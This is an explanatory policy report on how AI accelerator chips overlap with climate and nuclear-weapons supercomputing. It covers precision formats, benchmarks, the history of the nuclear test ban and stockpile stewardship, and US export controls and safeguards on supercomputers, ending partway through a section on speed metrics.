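# AI chips in scientific supercomputing and nuclear weapons simulation

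## What simulation and AI training ask of a computer

A supercomputer links thousands of processors to work on one problem. Governments, universities and companies use the largest ones to model the climate, new materials, airflow over wings and, in a few countries, nuclear weapons. Most of the largest machines now do the bulk of their arithmetic on accelerators, chips that carry out many operations in parallel and work alongside or in place of an ordinary processor (CPU). The usual accelerator is a graphics processor (GPU), and AI companies train their models on the same kinds of chip. Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues observe in *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (2024) that one system often runs both AI and scientific work.

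This overlap matters for policy because some researchers want states to agree on limits to the computing used for AI, and such limits would apply to hardware that also runs climate models and nuclear weapons simulations. How far states can distinguish AI training from simulation, or apply different rules to them, depends on the calculations each performs.

### Cells and time steps

A physical simulation first divides space into pieces. In a climate model, these are the cells of a three-dimensional grid covering the globe, and each cell holds a few numbers, such as its temperature and humidity. The computer solves equations for every cell, passes the results to neighbouring cells and solves the equations again, as the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) explains in *Climate Models*. Each round advances the simulation by one time step. *Climate Modeling*, from NOAA's Geophysical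 Fluid Dynamics Laboratory, explains that within each step the program calculates how fast each cell is warming or cooling, treats that rate as constant for a short interval and updates the cell.

The simplest example is heat spreading along a metal bar. If Tᵢ is the temperature of cell number i, one time step is

new Tᵢ = Tᵢ + k × (Tᵢ₋₁ − 2Tᵢ + Tᵢ₊₁),

where k is a constant that depends on the metal, the cell width and the length of the step. A cell cooler than the average of its two neighbours warms up. Real codes track many more quantities with much harder equations, but the pattern of local updates is common to a great deal of science. Finer detail is expensive: halving the width of the cells in all three dimensions gives eight times as many of them, and usually forces shorter time steps too.

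Many codes must solve one large system of equations that links all the cells, because they cannot step forward cell by cell in this way. The matrix (table) of coefficients for such a system is mostly zeros, since each cell's equation involves only that cell and its neighbours. A matrix like this is called sparse, while one with few zeros is called dense.

### Parameters and matrix multiplication

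An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with an input. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. In training, the computer multiplies the input by one matrix of parameters after another to make a prediction (the forward pass). It then compares the prediction with the real text and works backwards through the same matrices to find how a small change in each parameter would alter the error (the backward pass). It adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, then repeats the process with more text.

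Nearly all of this is matrix multiplication, so the number of operations is easy to estimate. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, and the backward pass takes twice as many operations. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* uses these counts to derive the usual rule of thumb that training a transformer, the design behind today's language models, takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

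Some simulations also spend most of their time multiplying dense matrices. HPCG Benchmark's *HPCG, HPL, STREAMS* names materials science as a field with such programs, but adds that very many applications are different. Those applications differ from dense-matrix programs in how much arithmetic they do on each number they fetch from memory.

Accelerators can do arithmetic much faster than they can move data to and from memory. According to *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024), Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 299 eight-bit multiply-and-add operations in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its main memory. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ of these operations but moves only about 3n² bytes for the two inputs and the result, at one byte per number. That is n/3 operations per byte, so the arithmetic units can be kept busy once n exceeds about 900. The matrices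 in large AI models are often bigger than that.

Each update of the metal bar, by contrast, takes five operations and moves 16 bytes (eight in and eight out, for 64-bit numbers), even if the chip fetches every temperature only once. That is about 0.3 operations per byte. Nvidia's H200 could do seven ordinary 64-bit operations per byte, based on figures from Dongarra and colleagues, so more than nine-tenths of its capacity would sit idle, and a faster arithmetic unit would not help. Memory speed limits most scientific simulations in this way, as *Scaling the memory wall using mixed-precision* (2025) notes, although a few programs dominated by dense matrices have gained a lot from AI-style arithmetic. When memory speed is the limit, shorter numbers help only because the chip can move more of them in the same time. *Mixed-precision numerics in scientific applications* (Kashi, Lu and colleagues,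 2024) puts the maximum gain from halving their length at a factor of two.

Memory also slows parts of AI training. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) reports timings for one layer of BERT, an early language model. Matrix multiplication made up 99.8% of the operations but only 61% of the running time. The rest of the time went to small steps that mostly wait for data from memory.

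### How a computer stores a number

Computers hold most scientific quantities as floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. Carson (2026), in *Balancing Inexactness in Mixed Precision Matrix Computations*, writes the general form as

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − offset) × 1.fraction,

where the offset is a constant that allows for negative powers. One bit stores the sign. The exponent bits set the range, meaning how large or small a number can get, and the fraction bits set the precision, meaning how finely the format divides the space between one power of two and the next.

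FP64, or double precision, has long been the standard in simulation. AI mostly uses formats of 16 bits or fewer. FP8 comes in two versions. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) names each version after its number of exponent bits (E) and mantissa, or fraction, bits (M).

| Format | Bits | Exponent / fraction bits | Largest number | Smallest normal number | Decimal digits (about) |
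|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 64 | 11 / 52 | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ | 16 |
| FP32 | 32 | 8 / 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 7 |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 / 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 2 |
| FP16 | 16 | 5 / 10 | 65,504 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 8 | 5 / 2 | 57,344 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 4 / 3 | 448 | 0.016 | 1 |

BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits but divide them differently. BF16 covers the full range of FP32 with fewer digits of precision. FP16 has about one more decimal digit than BF16 but overflows above 65,504.

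Suppose a cell in a simulation starts at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, and warms by 0.1 kelvin at every time step. FP16 has ten fraction bits, which give it 1,024 evenly spaced values between 256 and 512, each 0.25 apart. The first step gives 300.1, which the computer rounds to 300, the nearest value it can store. Every later step repeats this, so after a hundred steps the cell is still at 300 kelvin when it should have reached 310. In FP64, values near 300 are about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ apart, and the same hundred steps reach 310 with an error smaller than a hundred-billionth of a degree.

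FP32 would handle this case, but not every case. A drift of one kelvin per century, added in half-hour steps, is about 0.0000006 kelvin per step, and FP32 cannot register a change that small in a temperature near 300 kelvin. Programmers can avoid this problem by keeping the running total in a wider format than the numbers they add to it. Matrix units, the parts of a chip built to multiply blocks of numbers, use the same method. They can take inputs in FP16 or BF16 and add up the products in FP32, as Agullo, Anzt and colleagues explain in *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026).

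Rounding errors also build up with the size of a problem. The standard guarantees for many matrix methods hold only while the number of equations, multiplied by the rounding error of a single operation, stays below one. Carson points out that these guarantees therefore don't hold in 16-bit arithmetic for systems of 10,000 equations or more, which is small for a supercomputer. These are worst-case bounds, and actual errors often partly cancel. Carson also stresses that a simulation already contains errors from its equations and its grid, so digits much smaller than those errors may be wasted. FP64 has lasted partly because it gives robust answers without a separate analysis of every program.

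AI training needs much less precision. Many slightly different sets of parameters predict text about equally well, so an error in the third digit of one parameter rarely matters. Micikevicius and colleagues trained a language model of 22 billion parameters with the inputs to its matrix multiplications reduced to FP8. It finished with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 7.24, against 7.21 for the 16-bit version. Because FP8 covers a narrow range, the software first multiplies each block of numbers by a scaling factor so that its largest values fit the format.

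### Counting operations, and three benchmarks

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of floating-point numbers. FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second, and an exaflop/s is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* relates a training run to its hardware by multiplying speed by time to get the total FLOP. If 10,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, they complete the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of the example above in about 17 days.

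Neither figure means much without the number format. According to Dongarra and colleagues, the H200 reaches 67 trillion FLOP/s in FP64 on its matrix units and 989 trillion in FP16. Agullo and colleagues hope their field will stop quoting FLOP/s without the format, because a 4-bit operation is so different from a 64-bit one.

Three benchmarks measure a supercomputer's speed, each on a different kind of work. High-Performance Linpack (HPL), the basis of the twice-yearly TOP500 ranking, solves a dense system of linear equations in FP64. For n equations, it performs about ⅔n³ operations on n² numbers, so memory barely limits its speed and the score comes close to the chips' peak FP64 speed.

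HPL-MxP solves the same kind of problem as HPL to the same final accuracy but allows shorter number formats along the way. As Dongarra and Luszczek (2025) explain in *HPL-MxP Benchmark*, the computer first factorises the matrix, the step that takes the most computation, in a format that may be as short as FP16, and uses the factors to get a rough solution. It then checks that solution against the original equations in FP64, uses the factors again to estimate a correction, and repeats until the answer is as accurate as HPL's. The score is HPL's operation count divided by the total time. Dongarra and Luszczek warn that this is not FLOP/s in the traditional sense, since most of the operations are not 64-bit. Lockwood is more critical in an online note, *HPL-MxP*, arguing that the benchmark mostly measures the low-precision speed of the matrix units, because factorisation takes almost all the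 time on a large machine, and that its test matrices are easier to solve than HPL's. The emphasis on low-precision speed is useful for estimating how fast a scientific machine could do AI-style arithmetic.

The third benchmark, High Performance Conjugate Gradients (HPCG), solves a sparse system like those that arise from cells and their neighbours. Heroux and Dongarra, who proposed it, argued that HPL had become an unreliable guide for a growing set of scientific programs. HPCG's arithmetic and memory traffic both grow in proportion to the size of the problem, so memory speed strongly affects the score. HPCG Benchmark places most real applications somewhere between HPL and HPCG. El Capitan, the largest US weapons-laboratory machine, scores 1.809 exaflop/s on HPL, 16.7 on HPL-MxP and 0.017 on HPCG, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

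### Agreements that count computing

A compute agreement is an agreement between states that limits or monitors the computing used for AI. Its drafters count chips or operations because a model's abilities are much harder to check. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* judges current techniques for examining the inside of a model inadequate for reliably proving anything to another party. Computing is a more practical target because the most advanced models require it, it takes up large and visible data centres, inspectors can count it, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. But counting chips or operations does not show what they are used for. At its HPL speed, El Capitan would perform 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as many as the training run in the example, in 38 days of FP64 arithmetic without training a model. Drafters therefore have to decide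 how to treat scientific computing. If they make no special provision, limits meant for AI companies will also bind weather centres and weapons laboratories. If they write a science exemption, a clause that frees scientific computing from some or all of the agreement's duties, they leave large numbers of AI-capable chips under lighter rules, and a state could use those chips to train models.

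## Weapons simulation and the end of nuclear testing, 1945 to 2008

States have already faced the question of scientific computing in one arms agreement, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The treaty prohibits nuclear explosions but does not limit computer simulation. By then, the US weapons laboratories were developing simulations to take over much of the work of testing. They had used computers for half a century, but had always been able to check the results against real explosions.

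### What weapons codes compute

Some stages of a nuclear explosion last only billionths of a second, and the explosion creates conditions like those inside a star. Instruments record only part of this, so designers have always had to calculate the rest. In *Delivering Insight*, a history written for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Larzelere (2009) recounts that scientists used ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to test ideas for the hydrogen bomb and to estimate its yield, the energy it would release. Throughout the Cold War, the three US weapons laboratories kept buying the most powerful computers available. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear parts of US weapons, and Sandia is responsible for the other parts, such as firing systems and parachutes.

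The general physics in these codes is public. Hydrodynamics treats the materials as fluids, because even metals flow under the pressure of a detonation, and follows the shock waves that run through them. Radiation transport tracks how energy travels through the materials, which depends on their opacity, or how strongly they absorb radiation. Both calculations need data on how materials behave, including the equation of state, which relates a material's pressure to its density and temperature. *Computer Simulations in Support of National Security* (1998), an article in Livermore's magazine *Science & Technology Review*, describes a series of models that supplies such data, starting with quantum-mechanical calculations of how atoms bond and moving through larger and larger scales to the behaviour of a complete weapon.

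Like a climate model, a weapons code divides space into cells and advances in time steps. The problem is hard because the physical processes constantly affect one another, often in strongly nonlinear ways. Frank Bobrowicz of Los Alamos wrote in 1991 that predicting a weapon's behaviour from theory alone would need far more computing power than anyone had yet had available.

Because designers could test their weapons, they managed with codes that used simplified physics and mostly worked in one or two dimensions, assuming the weapon was symmetrical in the others. When a simulation disagreed with an underground test, they adjusted numerical "knobs" in the code until the two matched, Livermore's Randy Christensen recalled.

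### Stewardship without tests

The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests between July 1945 and September 1992. Congress ended the testing. According to Mistry's *India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1998), the Senate voted in August 1992 to allow at most five tests a year and to halt all testing by September 1996. President George H. W. Bush signed the legislation that October, and in 1993 President Clinton announced he would extend the moratorium and seek a treaty.

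The laboratory directors still had to certify each year that the weapons were safe and would work. The weapons were growing older than their designers had planned, the government had stopped developing new ones, and manufacturers could not always make replacement parts identical to the originals. Vic Reis, who took charge of the weapons complex at the Department of Energy in August 1993, responded with a programme called stockpile stewardship. It combined new experimental facilities, closer monitoring of the stored weapons, and simulation on a larger scale than anyone had attempted. Reis told Larzelere that he had also wanted to save the laboratories, and that without underground tests "this was the opportunity to do virtual testing".

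The computing part was the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI), which received its first budget for 1996. It was "accelerated" because a new code was of little use until someone had compared its results with records of old tests, and most of the people who understood those records would retire within about ten years.

### How the laboratories arrived at 100 teraFLOP/s

In 1994, Christensen and his Livermore colleague Charlie McMillan worked out how fast a computer the programme would need. They began with a two-dimensional simulation of part of the weapon's first stage, which took 500 hours on a Cray Y-MP, a leading supercomputer of the time. Larzelere reproduces their reasoning, in which a teraFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second:

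| Step | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional run with existing codes | – | 500 Cray hours |
| Move to three dimensions | × 1,000 | 500,000 Cray hours |
| Replace adjusted factors with fuller physics | × 100 | 50 million Cray hours |
| Finish within 100 hours | ÷ 100 hours | 500,000 Crays at once |
| Multiply by the peak speed of one Cray | × 333 million FLOP/s | 167 teraFLOP/s |

The simulations had to be three-dimensional because cracks and corrosion in an ageing weapon are not symmetrical. The factor of 100 allowed for physics that would replace the old adjustable parameters. The limit was 100 hours, about four days, so that an analyst would still remember the question when the answer arrived and have time to try again.

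Los Alamos and Sandia checked the calculation independently, and ASCI set its goal at 100 teraFLOP/s, allowing for more efficient programming. The estimate was rough, since halving or doubling the physics factor alone would change the result to 83 or 333 teraFLOP/s. Christensen and McMillan expected later research to push the figure both up and down. The laboratories did not consider 100 teraFLOP/s enough for the long term, and Science & Technology Review called it the "entry-level" capability for stewardship.

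But the run they had in mind was small by the standards of AI training. A machine working at 167 teraFLOP/s for 100 hours performs 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, one hundred-thousandth of the 6 × 10²⁴ in the earlier language model example. El Capitan could perform those 6 × 10¹⁹ operations in about half a minute at its HPL speed.

### Machines built from ordinary processors

Livermore's most powerful computer at the time reached 13.7 billion FLOP/s, so the goal required a 7,000-fold increase in ten years. The laboratories' codes ran mainly on Cray machines with a few very fast, specialised processors, a design that was nearing its limits. ASCI chose instead to connect thousands of cheap microprocessors of the kind found in desktop computers. Many specialists doubted the plan because they expected that programmers would be unable to divide one problem among so many processors, and that at least one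 of the thousands of parts would always be broken.

The first machine, ASCI Red, used 9,216 of Intel's Pentium Pro processors. ASCI's leaders decided to buy it in January 1995, when the fastest computer in the world reached 0.17 teraFLOP/s on the Linpack benchmark. In 1996, Red became the first computer to pass one teraFLOP/s. It was installed at Sandia for all three laboratories to use. Larger systems from other manufacturers followed. In October 2005, Livermore commissioned Purple, an IBM machine with more than 12,000 commercial microprocessors and a speed of 100 teraFLOP/s. BlueGene/L, which IBM installed there the same year, had more than 131,000 simpler, low-power processors and a peak of 360 teraFLOP/s.

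ASCI cost more than $5.2 billion in its first decade. According to Larzelere, only about 15% of this went to computers, and most of it paid for people to develop the codes and tools. ASCI's reliance on mass-market parts created a long-term dependence of weapons simulation on whatever the commercial chip industry was making in volume. The programme continues as Advanced Simulation and Computing under the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which has overseen US nuclear weapons since 2000. NNSA (2024) counts El Capitan among the programme's results.

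### How the treaty came to ban only explosions

Negotiations on the test ban opened in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva. Johnson, who reported on the talks from Geneva and had earlier campaigned for a ban with Greenpeace, gives the fullest account in *Unfinished Business* (2009). The five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) met privately to decide what the treaty would still allow, which they called "activities not prohibited". Candidates included laboratory experiments, simulation and various small explosions.

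The nuclear powers disagreed mainly over how large a nuclear explosion the treaty should permit. The United States wanted to allow yields up to the equivalent of 1.8 kilograms of conventional explosive, Britain about 45 kilograms, Russia 10 tons and France 100 to 300 tons. France said openly that the treaty must leave room for "the acquisition of simulation capabilities", which it had not yet perfected. In June 1995, it announced a last series of underground tests and then carried out six, partly to prepare its laboratories to maintain the arsenal without testing.

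That summer, the Pentagon was pressing for a threshold of 500 tons. Then JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reported that tests of less than a kiloton would do little for the safety of the stockpile, while campaigners sent the White House large numbers of letters. On 11 August, Clinton announced his support for a ban with no threshold. He said that the Energy Secretary and the laboratory directors had assured him that stewardship could maintain the deterrent.

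He also attached six conditions to US membership. They included a well-funded stewardship programme, modern nuclear laboratories, the ability to resume testing, and a readiness to leave the treaty if the government could no longer certify a critical weapon. Johnson sees them as a trade-off intended to placate critics in the laboratories and win support in Congress and the Pentagon. Britain and Russia later accepted the zero threshold with similar conditions. Computing was thus part of the bargain behind the ban, although the conditions were not in the treaty and concerned stewardship as a whole. Congress increased ASCI's budget from $85 million in 1996 to $747 million in 2001.

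The treaty uses Australia's wording, which prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". Simulations are not explosions, so they needed no exemption.

### The loophole dispute

Some governments wanted the treaty to cover simulation. Indonesia argued in 1994 that it should extend to "testing through super-computer simulation", and in 1995 formally proposed banning all weapons testing, explosive or not. It withdrew the proposal in February 1996, but Iran put similar language into a draft treaty later that month.

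India's position hardened in stages. According to Mistry, India was enthusiastic about the test ban in 1994 and had only technical concerns. In May 1995, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended that treaty indefinitely without getting a disarmament timetable from the nuclear powers. India then demanded that the test ban include a timetable and also prohibit laboratory tests and subcritical tests, which use nuclear material but produce no self-sustaining chain reaction. The text it offered that June would have prohibited any release of nuclear energy caused by compressing nuclear material. This would have covered some laboratory experiments but not simulation, since a calculation releases no nuclear energy. Outlook India's *The scope of CTBT* reports that India later wanted to delete the word "explosion" so that the ban would also cover computer simulation. India's ambassador,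 Arundhati Ghose, dismissed the draft as a "nuclear weapon test explosion ban treaty".

The objection had substance. The United States described stewardship as maintenance, but according to a book from National Academies Press, ASCI aimed to simulate new weapon designs as well as the ageing of existing ones, without further test data. The treaty would also have preserved a large inequality. The United States could check its codes against records of more than 1,000 tests, while India had exploded a single device, in 1974.

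Simulation's dependence on test data was also the basis for the main argument on the other side. If simulations can be trusted only where past tests can confirm them, a country without test data cannot develop a reliable advanced weapon by computation alone, and a ban on explosions still restrains it. Even countries with test data faced limits. Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia, told Congress in 1996 that scientists still did not understand some aspects of nuclear explosive design "at the level of physical principles". France carried out six more tests despite worldwide protests and boycotts, which suggests that it took the need for data seriously. The argument is much weaker as a reply to India's complaint, however, because it implies that simulation favoured the countries that had tested most.

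A ban on weapons simulation would also have been hard to verify. When Germany and Sweden proposed to ban preparations for a test, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Australia objected that checking would be costly and that inspectors would struggle to define preparations or tell them from legitimate work. Simulation is even harder to check because an explosion shakes the ground and can release radioactive gas, while a calculation does neither. In 2006, 20 stations in the treaty's monitoring network detected a small North Korean test, even though the network was only 60% complete. To confirm that a laboratory was not simulating weapons, inspectors would have needed access to secret codes, and even then much of the physics would have resembled civilian research. ASCI itself paid the University of Chicago to simulate thermonuclear flashes on stars and the University of Utah to simulate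 accidental fires and explosions.

Limiting the size of computers would have been easier to check but would not have prevented weapons work. Science & Technology Review estimated that a 100-teraFLOP/s machine could repeat every calculation ever used to develop the US stockpile in less than two minutes. That is at most 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, which one Nvidia H200 could perform in about three minutes at its peak FP64 speed. Any cap low enough to prevent weapons work would also have prevented much ordinary science.

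India announced in June 1996 that it would not sign the treaty. Simulation probably did not decide the matter. Mistry gives much weight to India's elections that year and to a rule that the treaty could enter into force only after 44 named states, including India, had ratified it. India considered this rule an attack on its sovereignty. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in September 1996 over India's opposition. After testing weapons in May 1998, India said it was willing to discuss joining, though the treaty still allowed simulation. By the end of 2008, 180 states had signed the treaty, but it was not in force because nine of the 44 had not ratified it.

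### What carries over to a compute agreement

The test ban is a precedent for leaving scientific computing out of an arms agreement altogether. Its negotiators could do so because they were prohibiting a physical event, and computers were only one way of learning about such events. They never had to define a weapons simulation, inspect a supercomputer or decide how many processors a laboratory might own. (The United States did restrict sales of powerful computers abroad, but through its own export controls.)

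Drafters of a compute agreement cannot draw the line where the test ban did, because an AI training run produces an actual model, while a simulated explosion destroys nothing. To exempt science, they would have to define scientific computing and find a way to check it, which the test-ban negotiators avoided. The politics would also differ, because weapons laboratories accepted the end of testing partly in return for computers, which a compute agreement would limit. The laboratories would probably ask for an exemption, arguing that without simulation the pressure to test would return.

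During the test-ban talks, China sought an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions, arguing that a populous country short of energy and minerals could not give up a potentially useful technology for ever. It offered strict international monitoring and proposed to reserve the right for the nuclear powers. Opponents replied that a device for peaceful explosions is essentially the same as a bomb, and that allowing its use would give weapons laboratories a reason to keep designing nuclear devices. According to Johnson, Canada worked out a compromise with China. The treaty prohibits peaceful nuclear explosions, but a review conference may consider allowing them if every party agrees. The conference would then have to recommend an amendment, which also needs unanimous consent.

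The reasoning applies quite directly to chips that can run either a climate model or an AI training job, but refusing peaceful uses would disrupt more work with chips than it did with nuclear explosions. By 1996, the United States and the Soviet Union had both abandoned their programmes of peaceful explosions, and no country had asked the International Atomic Energy Agency for help with one, whereas climate centres and materials scientists use AI-capable chips every day.

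## Controls on exported supercomputers, 1980s to 2026

The test ban did not restrict computers, but the United States was already restricting their sale abroad. From the 1980s, a foreign weather service needed an export licence to buy an American supercomputer, and the licence could limit who used the machine and for what. These sales are the closest precedent for a science exemption, because the United States permitted powerful computing for stated scientific purposes and then tried to prevent its use for weapons.

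*U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998) traces the control system to 1984, when the United States and Japan negotiated a "Supercomputer Safeguard Plan" for exports to most other countries. The plan worked well for a few years because supercomputers were difficult to acquire or run in secret. They were large, manufacturers built only a few, and buyers depended on the maker for long-term support.

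### A Cray for the monsoon

India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, from December 1986, reports that the machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful computers took more than 150. US officials worried that the technology would reach the Soviet Union or that India would use it to design nuclear weapons. They had asked for Americans to operate the computer and for the right to make surprise inspections. India objected that both demands would infringe its sovereignty, and the United States had reportedly dropped them by that December.

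The United States and India signed an agreement in October 1987. An Indian spokesman said the supercomputer was for monsoon and agricultural research (*India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*, Los Angeles Times). K. Natwar Singh, a foreign affairs minister, told the upper house of India's parliament that the United States would release the Cray XMP-14 but not the more powerful XMP-24, although both used identical processors (Rajya Sabha, 1987).

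The Cray went to the national weather forecasting centre in New Delhi. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the machine remained under direct US security until 1994 and that the United States barred its use in space and nuclear research. According to *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993), the Indian press complained in May 1992 that the centre had turned away scientists who needed "urgent calculations" for a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. This is the best evidence that the conditions had some effect, and Cray cited the story as proof that its safeguards worked. The safeguards did stop people who asked openly, but we can infer little from the episode about whether they would have stopped someone with a weather account and a disguised program.

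In a second sale, Cray built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but the US government spent two years arguing over safeguards, and India withdrew in December 1992. By then India had spent a similar sum on developing its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked up to 256 small, readily available computers. The latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the undelivered Cray, though much less powerful than Cray's best machine. India could use the Param in its nuclear programme without restriction.

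Gary Milhollin, whose Wisconsin Project campaigned for tighter controls, considered the outcome a success because India had to build a weaker machine than it might have bought. But the refusal also left the United States with no right to see what India ran on the replacement. US officials later asked to test a Param's performance, and India refused.

### Weather computers in China

The clearest known case of weapons researchers using a weather computer comes from China. CIA's *The Galaxy-II Computer and Nuclear-Related Research* (1994) describes nuclear weapons work on a Chinese-built machine at the National Meteorological Center in Beijing. Forecasting used the computer for at least four to six hours a day, which left time for other users. The analysts thought the weapons researchers were most likely testing software before their own Galaxy-II arrived that November, as American designers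 often did with new machines. They thought design work was less likely because the centre was fairly open and outsiders, including foreigners, might have noticed.

The Clinton administration agreed in late 1993 to let Cray sell a supercomputer to China for weather forecasting. CIA analysts warned that a Cray at the weather centre would be far more useful to weapons designers than the Galaxy-II, and that safeguards "could detect but not prevent" its diversion.

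The fullest account of such safeguards in practice is about later IBM machines at China's weather service, the largest of which reached 1.65 petaFLOP/s (1.65 × 10¹⁵ operations per second). The US government required an American citizen to check the logs, and IBM assigned Zaphiris Christidis, who was already there tuning the weather programs. The logs recorded details such as each program's name and running time. Every three months, Christidis sorted the logged jobs into categories and sent a report to IBM's Washington office, which passed it to the government. Officials from the US embassy and the Defense Department sometimes visited. Christidis told The Next Platform that nothing had ever looked "remotely suspicious".

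Christidis had full access to the logs and knew what normal weather jobs looked like, which made him a better monitor than a visiting official. But he worked for the company selling the machines, and a user can give a program any name. The clean record is also hard to interpret because a Chinese laboratory doing secret work would have been unlikely to choose an American computer for it, as The Next Platform points out.

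Some licence conditions did more to limit who could use a supercomputer than to check what it was used for. Tech Monitor reported that the United States made the Hong Kong Observatory keep its Cray under camera surveillance 24 hours a day and admit only a handful of cleared officers. The observatory's own senior scientific officer for forecasting was not allowed to use it.

Such safeguards were impractical for a machine that many people shared. When Cray wanted to sell one to a network of Israeli universities, a US official objected that "safeguards are impossible with such wide access", according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*. Cray argued that the openness was a safeguard, since a bomb designer would not want to expose secret data and software on a shared network. The Energy Department was persuaded and supported the sale, but it opposed some smaller machines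 for individual universities, where weapons work would be easier to hide.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues export licences, eventually published a standard set of conditions, *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*. The buyer promises not to use the computer for nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons. It must monitor the machine around the clock, inspect programs as necessary, remove any that break the conditions and keep usage logs for at least two years. US officials may inspect on short notice and analyse the programs that have run. Nobody may use the computer remotely without permission. The plan defines remote use as being able to create, load or execute a program, which excludes entering data into an approved program, as a bank customer does.

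### Unlicensed sales to Russian weapons laboratories

In January 1996, the Clinton administration relaxed the controls and divided countries into four tiers, with Russia and China in the third. Civilian buyers there could import computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) without a licence, while military and weapons users needed a licence for anything above 2,000. The seller had to decide which kind of user the buyer was. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, found that computer licences granted fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

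Two Russian nuclear weapons laboratories, Chelyabinsk-70 and Arzamas-16, first tried to buy American computers under export licences. The Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says “No” to Supercomputers for Russia’s Nuclear Weapon Labs* gives the stated purpose as environmental modelling and nuclear safety. After the United States turned them down, the laboratories bought other machines without licences.

Silicon Graphics shipped four computers worth $650,000 to Chelyabinsk-70 in September 1996, the Arms Control Association reported, and upgrades followed in January 1997. Silicon Graphics (1997) said it had understood the computers were for environmental research. But in 1995 a Commerce Department guide for exporters had listed Chelyabinsk-70's product line as "development of nuclear weapons" and its civilian line as not applicable, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Russia’s Nuclear Labs Get U.S.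 Supercomputers*. An IBM subsidiary sold 17 computers to Arzamas-16 for $2.1 million in autumn 1996, with the help of two Russian companies.

The investigations began after Russia's minister of atomic energy, Viktor Mikhailov, announced in January 1997 that his country had acquired the machines to help maintain its nuclear arsenal. The IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 and paid a criminal fine of $8.5 million and a civil penalty of $171,000. Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty in 2003 and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $1 million and a civil penalty of $182,000.

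Science was the cover story for both sales, but a reliable check on the buyer's identity would have stopped them without any analysis of programs, because the laboratories were well-known weapons sites. Such a check would not have been enough at the Beijing weather centre, a genuine scientific institution that let weapons researchers use its computer.

### What inspectors could check

Congress responded in November 1997 with a law covering exports to the 50 countries in the third tier. Sellers had to give the Commerce Department ten days' notice of any sale above 2,000 MTOPS, and officials had to visit every such computer after delivery. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reports the results for the first year:

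| Destination | Computers exported | Computers checked |
|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| Other countries | 55 | 20 |
| Total | 390 | 104 |

China refused all such visits on grounds of sovereignty until June 1998, when it agreed to allow them under certain conditions. But 82 computers shipped after the agreement still could not be visited because their buyers had no Chinese end-user certificate. According to *Concerns Over High Performance*, China's conditions made the agreement "useless".

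Inspectors were to confirm each computer's serial number and location, ask about remote access and look for signs of military involvement, such as security that seemed too strict for a commercial site. All 104 completed checks were favourable. One unfinished check found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user, so visits could detect a machine that had gone to the wrong place.

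The inspections revealed much less about what a machine was doing. Energy Department laboratory officials told GAO in 1998 that it was easy to conceal how a computer was being used, and that the inspectors had no computer training. Experts could find out by examining the machine's internal data, but this would be costly and intrusive. Many licences already allowed similar checks, but Commerce officials said they no longer reviewed logs, had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They considered monitoring the exporter's responsibility. Because the government did not use all these powers, its experience can't show how well thorough inspection of programs and logs would have worked.

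### Three measures of speed

All these rules depended on a number for each computer's speed. The first widely used measure, composite theoretical performance (CTP), is the source of the MTOPS figures. It gave each processor a score of

operations per second (in millions) × (1/3 + word length / 96),

where the word length is the number of bits in each operand. A 64-bit operation counted in full, a 32-bit operation counted as two-thirds and a 16-bit operation as half. For processors that shared memory, the formula took the fastest one's score and added 75% of each of the others'.

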